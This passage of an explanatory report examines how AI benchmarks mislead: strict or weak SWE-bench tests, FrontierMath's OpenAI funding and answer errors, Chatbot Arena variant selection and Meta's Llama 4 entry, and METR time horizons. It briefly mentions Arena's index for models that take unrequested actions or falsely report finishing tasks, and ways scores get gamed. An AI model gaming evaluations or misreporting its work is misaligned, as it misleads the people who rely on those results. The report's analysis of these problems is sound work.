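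Aggarwal and Hu then tested their verdicts by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests on flagged tasks, and 61% now passed. Since loosening any test makes it easier to pass, they also loosened tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed there. The difference is good evidence that strict tests had rejected many working patches. If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the 30 leading systems would solve 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks, but Aggarwal and Hu call this an upper bound because some of the patches are probably wrong.

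They also cite a study of the opposite fault, tests that are too weak. The same 30 systems had produced patches that passed the original tests, and stronger tests rejected about 20% of them. A score on Verified therefore leaves out some correct patches and counts some incorrect ones. These errors may partly cancel out, but not equally for every model. Loosening the strict tests would change the rank of 28 of the 30 systems, and strengthening the weak tests changed the rank of all 30.

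### Developers' speed with and without AI

METR had earlier measured how much time AI saves, which is closer to what an employer wants to know. In a trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in public projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

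The best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR suggests that its merge study makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. If half of the patches that pass tests still need work, a developer has to check which ones do, and someone who knows the code well may finish faster alone.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time. Both differences could be due to chance. METR considered the estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so stayed out of the trial or held back the tasks they most wanted its help with. METR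 thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by then than it had a year earlier.

### Coding tests in use at the end of 2026

Companies kept quoting the older benchmarks after their problems were known. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 included a SWE-Bench Pro score with a note about evidence of memorization, and that Anthropic attached a similar footnote to its results for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI also reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", a test that nobody outside the company can examine.

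Most of the newer tests try to get closer to a maintainer's judgment. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), maintainers of public projects wrote criteria for whether they would merge a solution, and a solution that misses an essential criterion gets zero. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The choice of tasks matters a great deal here too. Opus 5.5 led a model called SWE-2 by 54.6% to 50.0% on the previous version, and leads it by 45.5% to 23.9% on the new one. Cognition sells its own coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such products.

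Other benchmarks have also tried to fix the problem of the hidden function name. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has an AI agent write tests to suit each submitted solution, following instructions from experts. A model that chose `read_type_hint` shouldn't fail because of the name, but its score now depends on how well the agent writes tests. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, gives a model a finished program that it can run but not read, and the model has to write a new program that behaves the same. The tests check only behavior, so the names inside the code don't matter. But the original programs are public, and Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised version with 50 tasks, acknowledges that models may have seen some of them in training.

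Private code reduces that risk but is hard to get. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from companies for work such as billing and tax calculation. The best system tested solves 38.8%, but the benchmark has only ten tasks, so each is worth ten percentage points.

SWE-CoWork, a test published in November 2026, puts models in a simulated software company where 26 simulated colleagues each know part of what a job requires and sometimes contradict one another. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that check for the requested changes but fully completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. As with Harvey's legal tasks, a model fails an assignment if it misses one requirement.

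## FrontierMath, its answer errors and its saturation

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the solutions, and in 2026 Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems. Mathematicians wrote new problems for the benchmark, Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. These features had seemed to protect it from two flaws in SWE-bench, whose answers were public and whose tests rejected some good solutions.

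### Problems with answers a program can check

FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three as running from undergraduate problems to problems suited to an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, which Epoch added later, is research-level mathematics. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

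The answer to a FrontierMath problem is often a whole number or a formula. A much easier question in the same format is how small the largest of four positive whole numbers can be if every selection from them has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 meet this condition, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7. The answer is 7 because no set with a smaller largest number works.

For each problem, the model submits a short Python program that returns its answer. It can reason and run code first, within a limit of a million tokens. It gets one point for a correct answer and no credit for its reasoning.

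This makes grading easy, but the model doesn't have to prove anything. It could find the 7 by trying every set of four small numbers. On a harder problem, it could calculate a few simple cases, spot a pattern and guess the rest. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post by someone who has helped choose problems for mathematics competitions, argues that problems with numerical answers rarely demand as much creativity as proofs. The writer sees no reason in theory why they couldn't, but has found it surprisingly hard to write ones that do.

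### OpenAI's funding and access

OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI has the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch held back so that it could test models on problems whose solutions no developer had seen. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

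Few people knew about this arrangement on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. The company's chart showed o3 solving 25.2% of FrontierMath, compared with 2.0% for the previous best model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, Epoch added a line to its FrontierMath paper that thanked OpenAI for its "support". The funding became widely known only in January, through *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who had written problems had not known who was paying.

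The title of Meyer (2025), *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*, comes from the AI critic Gary Marcus's description of how OpenAI had presented o3. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply to the LessWrong post. He said that the contract had stopped Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch conceded in a later statement that it could at least have told all the contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

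Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, though only verbally. Commenters on the post pointed out that even a company that honored such an agreement could test many versions of a model on the problems and keep whichever changes raised the score.

When Meyer's article appeared, OpenAI had not answered his question about whether it had used its access in training o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the 25% score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

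### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

In April 2025, after o3 went on sale, Epoch published its own result for the model, a score of about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, but the headlines used the higher one.

OpenAI had tested a different model from the one it released. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had run its own benchmark on the December version, said every version OpenAI released was smaller. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had since optimized o3 for speed and everyday use. He still considered it a much better model.

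The amount of computing probably differed too. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning OpenAI let it do far more computing than usual on each problem. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used a more powerful harness.

Epoch's third explanation was that the two groups had used different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch. This difference can't explain the whole gap if the larger set included the smaller one. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the same model had failed all the other 110 problems, it would still have scored about 16%.

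*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) advises readers to check version numbers rather than distrust benchmarks. But that wouldn't have helped in December, because the model that scored 25% was not the one customers later got. Epoch's test also did not settle whether OpenAI's access had helped o3, since OpenAI had the solutions to most of Epoch's 290 problems as well.

### The June 2026 correction

In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The share rose after people completed the review. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes.

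| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The 147 faulty problems make up 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". One slip in a long calculation changes the reference answer, so the grader rejects correct answers.

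The effect on scores is easy to estimate. Suppose that a share e of the problems are faulty and no model gets credit for them. A model that solves a share r of the sound problems then scores

(1 − e)r.

With e at 42%, a model that solves 87% of the sound problems scores only about 50%. Every model scored higher on the corrected version, so the old scores had understated what the models could do. The ranking of models stayed much the same, which fits the formula, since faulty problems shrink every score by the same factor. The formula is a simplification, because a model will sometimes match a wrong answer by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

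The errors probably also explain part of what had looked like a limit on the models' ability. By October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch estimated that less than 70% were within reach of the models of the time, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. If the faulty problems were impossible to solve, models could have solved at most 58%, although some of the problems they solved were probably faulty ones where a model happened to match the answer key.

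The errors may have lowered people's scores too. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports a competition on a small, unrepresentative set of the problems. The average team solved 19%, and all the teams together solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. These figures predate the corrections, so the human results are a poor baseline for scores on the new version.

### Tier 4 from 13% to 97.6%

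The best score on Tier 4 rose from 13% in 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. In the table below, the number of problems solved is calculated from the score.

| Date | Best model | Score | Private problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| June 2026, corrected version | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| September 2026, corrected version | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

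The corrections explain little of this rise. Of the original 50 problems, 31 were sound. Even if all six of GPT-5 Pro's correct answers were on those 31, it solved about a fifth of them, far below 88%.

OpenAI's access to the solutions can't be the main explanation either. Anthropic has no such access, yet its Claude Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark in June. A table in OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* also shows Fable 5 ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, by 87.8% to 83.0%. OpenAI may still have gained a few points from its access, but a model can evidently score close to the top without it.

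At this level the score is too coarse to rank the best models. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public, so Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* scores models on the other 41. Each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's 40 correct answers give a 95% confidence interval from about 87% to just under 100%, and chance could explain its four-problem lead over Fable 5. OpenAI also reports the best score a model reached at any effort setting, which tends to raise results slightly, and rounds this score to 98% in its opening paragraphs.

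OpenAI's announcement describes Tier 4 as saturated. A perfect score would be only 2.4 points higher than Astra's. The announcement also quotes Epoch's Greg Burnham: "end of one era, start of another."

### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch had a successor, FrontierMath Erdős, ready in September 2026. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogs on a website. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August, looking for the most difficult and interesting. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a human solution to any of the 68 would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

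Open problems have no known answers, so there is no answer key that could leak or contain errors. The model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit and no internet access.

Bloom's list includes a general version of the question about four numbers. The first n powers of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form a set in which every selection has a different total, and the largest number is 2ⁿ⁻¹, or half of 2ⁿ. Some sets do slightly better, such as 3, 5, 6 and 7, where the largest number is 7 instead of 8. In 1931, Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, with the same fraction for every n. Checking individual sets could never prove this, because the conjecture covers sets of every size.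 GPT-6 Astra disproved it by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

This result doesn't count toward Astra's benchmark score. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices when Epoch ran the test, so Epoch measured Astra's spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Astra therefore had nearly twice the intended budget. When Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs, the disproof came to $405, so they left it out, which reduced the score from three problems (4%) to two (3%).

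| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 0% |

Epoch also gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, which cost over $220,000, Astra solved five of the problems, including the one about sets of numbers. It made another 172 attempts at 56 of the others and solved none of them.

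Lean proofs are reliable but expensive to write, so the scores may understate the models' mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem that an OpenAI model disproved in May. The written proof is 18 pages long, while the Lean version has 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because it has to prove a deep result that the written proof cites. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the Lean version.

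The 68 items also overlap a little. Three of them concern the fewest colors needed to color a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate item. Anyone who proved one of them would settle all three items, which together count for more than Astra's whole score at release.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs that month. The 17 are 25% of the list, but that isn't a benchmark score, because the people and models that solved them had no common budget or one-attempt limit. Later models may train on these solutions. Epoch can then compare models on the problems that were still open when their training data ended, though each new solution leaves fewer of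 those.

### What a near-perfect score said about research

High Tier 4 scores turned out to be a good sign that models could contribute to research. Five weeks after Epoch published Fable 5's score of 88%, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) dates to 1939. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more advances by Astra, including solutions to three Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). In November, Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

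The scores did not indicate how often a model would solve open problems. Fable 5 found the Jacobian counterexample and solved 88% of Tier 4, yet it solved none of Bloom's 68 problems within the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes but not their failures. A famous result shows that a model can solve an important open problem, but estimating its success rate requires a list of problems chosen in advance.

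A model can be valuable even if it rarely succeeds. At $300 per attempt and two successes in 68 attempts, each solution costs about $10,000, which is cheap for a result that would merit a paper in a good journal. Failed attempts do little harm when a computer can reject bad proofs, but they would take up much more time if mathematicians had to read every one.

First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, has experts do that reading. Its problems come from mathematicians' own research and have short, still unpublished solutions. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model solved six or seven of ten problems in June 2026, the same week Epoch corrected FrontierMath. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems for a total of $36, according to First Proof (2026). ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, solved nine for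 $1,888. The reviewers judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, a weakness that FrontierMath could not detect because it grades only the final answer.

All three benchmarks give the model a question that a mathematician has already chosen. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it "often much more difficult" to discover the key intermediate statements in his work than to prove them.

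Mathematicians' use of AI is more direct evidence of its value to them than benchmark scores are. Epoch found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. These figures depend on what authors choose to disclose, so some of the increase may come from greater openness.

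## Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 entry

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by public vote. It has no fixed set of questions and no answer key, so it is a benchmark only in a loose sense, but its leaderboard is one of the most quoted in the industry. A research group centered on the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in May 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. In April 2025, Meta advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a high Arena rating, but the rating was for a different version from the one Meta released.

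### How votes become ratings

A visitor to the site types a question and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie, or "both are bad". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so a company's reputation can't sway the voter. Arena calls each comparison a battle.

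Ranking models by their share of wins would favor those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks players in sports. It gives every model a rating, and the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)),

where a and b are the ratings of A and B. If A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56. A should therefore win 1/1.56, or about 64%, of its battles with B. A lead of 20 points means winning only about 53%. A program finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes.

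Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. A high rating therefore shows that voters preferred a model to its rivals, but not that its answers were good.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, cited "an experimental chat version" of Maverick "scoring ELO of 1417". (Elo is the chess rating system that Arena used at first.) The score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release*, researchers then noticed in Meta's documentation that this was not the version Meta had released. Meta had disclosed the difference, but anyone who saw only the leaderboard could easily have missed it.

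LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder, the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In an 8 April statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena added the released version to the site and promised to update its rules.

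Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that the released version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It wasn't a bad model for its time, though. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page lists it as 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks.

According to AINews, Meta's spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company often explores multiple variants of a model, and described the experimental one as optimized for chat. That explains why the variant existed, but not why Meta used its rating to advertise a different model. OpenAI's first FrontierMath score for o3 had the same problem, because it came from a version that customers never got.

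Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company that wants a rating published before a model's release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If it releases a different one, Arena removes the rating until it can test the public version.

### How testing many variants raises a score

The rating can be too high even when a company releases exactly the model it tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site at once and could publish the score of only one. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized.

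The researchers looked for these variants by collecting 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for questions about images. The counts are approximate because models sometimes give the wrong developer.

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1,400. Chance in the voting gives each measured rating an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will score about 1,420, although it is no better than the rest.

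| Variants tested | Average overstatement of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

An error of 10 points in a model's rating is realistic. If the model is compared with evenly matched opponents whose ratings are known, and there are no ties, the standard deviation of its estimated rating is about 347/√n points after n votes. Reducing that to 10 points takes about 1,200 votes, and Arena requires at least 1,000 before it publishes a rating.

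Singh and colleagues also tried this on the site by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy got 1,052 points and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores do not really differ. That is correct, but a company that can publish the 1,069 and keep the 1,052 private still benefits from the measurement error.

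The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. In Singh and colleagues' main simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although their summary gives about 100 points for only 10 variants. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation of identical submissions. The formula above gives about 14 points for the same case, so Arena's figure is reasonable if the gain comes only from luck.

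A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require their measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than chance would produce after 3,000 votes, so the variants would have to differ in how much voters like them. Real variants often do. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that is probably not all luck. Arena considers this kind of selection a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. But the variant that voters like best may not be the best for other work, and the Llama 4 episode suggests that Meta didn't think its voters' favorite was.

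Arena also points out that the effect of luck fades as new people vote. If a model's first 1,000 votes overstate its rating by 20 points, another 2,000 votes will reduce the overstatement to about 7 points, assuming all votes count equally. By then, though, the company may already have advertised the higher rating.

Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they don't know whether Meta's score of 1,417 was the highest of its 27 results. Luck was probably a minor factor in that score, since the experimental version's responses were visibly different in style from the released version's.

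### Unequal access to the votes

Testing on Arena also gives a company data. A developer that runs its own model for the site receives every question visitors ask it, and Arena shares some votes as well. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% it said the researchers had reported. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. The paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

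Companies with more variants on the site receive more questions, and Arena also shows some models more often. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of the sampled battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. These figures are the highest from many small daily samples, so they are biased upward, like the best score among many variants, but that bias is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience.

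The data could help a company because some of the questions visitors ask recur. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. Against a Llama model on 500 difficult questions from the site, the copies had win rates of 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. The improvement did not carry over to the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, where the copy with the most Arena data did slightly worse than the one with none.

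The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain, which Arena disputes because GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the answers. This is a fair objection to the exact figure. Rankings on these 500 questions closely match Arena's own, but a model trained for the test might not gain as much in human votes. The researchers think companies probably do use their Arena data this way, but did not show that any had.

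"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that Arena had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to users, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ratings because the mix of questions changes over time. Russian questions, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would keep a rating based mostly on questions in other languages.

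Arena accepted some of the criticisms and rejected others:

| Criticism | Arena's reply in 2025 | Rules as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies can test many variants | Denied favoritism, but agreed to state that any company may do so | Any company may, as far as capacity allows |
| Companies can keep poor results private | Defended publishing results only for public models | Results for unreleased models stay private |
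| Early votes inflate the published score | Called the effect small, but agreed to mark some scores as provisional | Scores stay "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive |
| Arena retires models without notice | Agreed to mark them | Arena keeps a public list |
| Some models appear far more often | Defended showing the best models more | New and leading models may still appear more often |

Arena also denied having a secret policy, pointing out that it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that companies may test several variants, which suggests the rules had been unclear. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score, but it has done neither. Its rules reserve only 20% of battles for pairs of public models, so up to 80% may involve an unreleased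 model.

### What voters reward

In 2024, the site's operators investigated why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of each answer to the rating calculation: its length and its numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. They measured the difference in length as

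(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

so 520 words against 500 gives only 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. If longer answers win more often than the models' ratings can explain, the calculation credits the extra wins to length instead of to the models.

With this correction, GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

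The corrected ranking may still be wrong. If an answer is longer because it explains each step, the correction can take away credit that the model deserves. Li and colleagues acknowledged this and hoped to run randomized trials, which could separate the effects of length and quality.

The operators later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues suspected were also influencing votes (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). The extended correction still doesn't directly measure whether a model flatters its user. Someone who asks a question based on a false belief may vote for the answer that agrees with that belief, even if the answer is plainly written.

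Voters can also miss factual errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. An Arena visitor with a medical question faces the same difficulty as the participants in the Oxford trial, who struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

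Arena measures which answers its visitors prefer, on questions they chose themselves and without knowing which model wrote them. These preferences are useful to a company building a general chatbot, and new questions are harder to memorize than a fixed test. But they are weak evidence of how well a model does professional work. The visitors include many software developers, and in one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned Star Trek but none mentioned Chaucer. When Singh and colleagues wrote their paper, the site also limited questions to 12,000 characters, which excluded most long documents.

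### Arena as a business

Arena is still free for visitors, but since September 2025 it has sold detailed analyses of models' performance to AI developers and other businesses. These sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, nearly double its January valuation (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

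The leaderboard influences funding decisions, product launches and publicity across the industry, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Arena sells services to the companies it ranks, which gives it a conflict of interest, though its founders insist that it is neutral. It publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check how it turns votes into ratings, but they cannot check the results it shares privately with developers.

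Arena now also tests models on coding, document analysis and factual accuracy. In October 2026 it added an Alignment Index, which checks whether a model takes actions nobody requested, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely reports that it has finished a task. OpenAI's models did best in the preliminary results, and Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Ordinary votes would be poor at detecting false reports of finished work, because a user who believes the report has no reason to vote against the model.

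## METR's time horizon, a score stated in hours of human work

An Arena rating compares a model only with other models on the site. METR, the nonprofit that showed SWE-bench patches to maintainers, wanted a score that people could understand without knowing the test. Its time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

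METR's chart of these horizons is one of the best known in AI. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists use it to argue that human-level AI is close, while people worried about AI safety use it as evidence of coming disaster. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the chart with helping to build support for slowing AI development.

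### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's tasks include writing a function and training a program to classify data. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of relevant experience, to complete the tasks as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts.

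METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR could not get valid times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

A model attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

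ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, β is the slope, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%. Every doubling of task length lowers the left side, the logarithm of the odds, by β.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the model has an 80% chance of success on tasks 2.3 doublings shorter than 4 hours, or about 48 minutes.

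| Time the task takes people | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

On the same curve, success reaches 99% only for tasks that take people about 70 seconds. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% ones. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR estimated that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

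### From 50 minutes to a work week

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than carrying out any single step. The first set had 170 tasks, which took people between one second and 16 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR thought the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024.

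The table gives the month in which METR published each estimate.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | March 2025 |
| o3 | about 110 minutes | April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes | December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | February 2026, corrected in March |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | May 2026 |
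| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | November 2026 |

David Rein, who built GPQA and now works at METR, discusses the figure for Opus 4.5 in AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

The later estimates are much less certain than they appear in the table. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). For Mythos Preview, the interval is 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. But even 5.3 hours would mean that the horizon had grown sixfold since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about a year earlier, and had doubled roughly every four months.

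The intervals are wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge these models. A ten-minute task that a model always solves provides almost no information about where its success rate falls to 50%. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about the original set, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time. One or two lucky successes there could noticeably lengthen a horizon, and a company could make successes more likely by training on similar machine learning and cybersecurity problems.

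METR's January 2026 update enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR described even this set as nearly saturated. Only five of the tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a model that solves three of them instead of two raises its success rate on them from 40% to 60%. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee (2026) had already warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart "might be obsolete soon".

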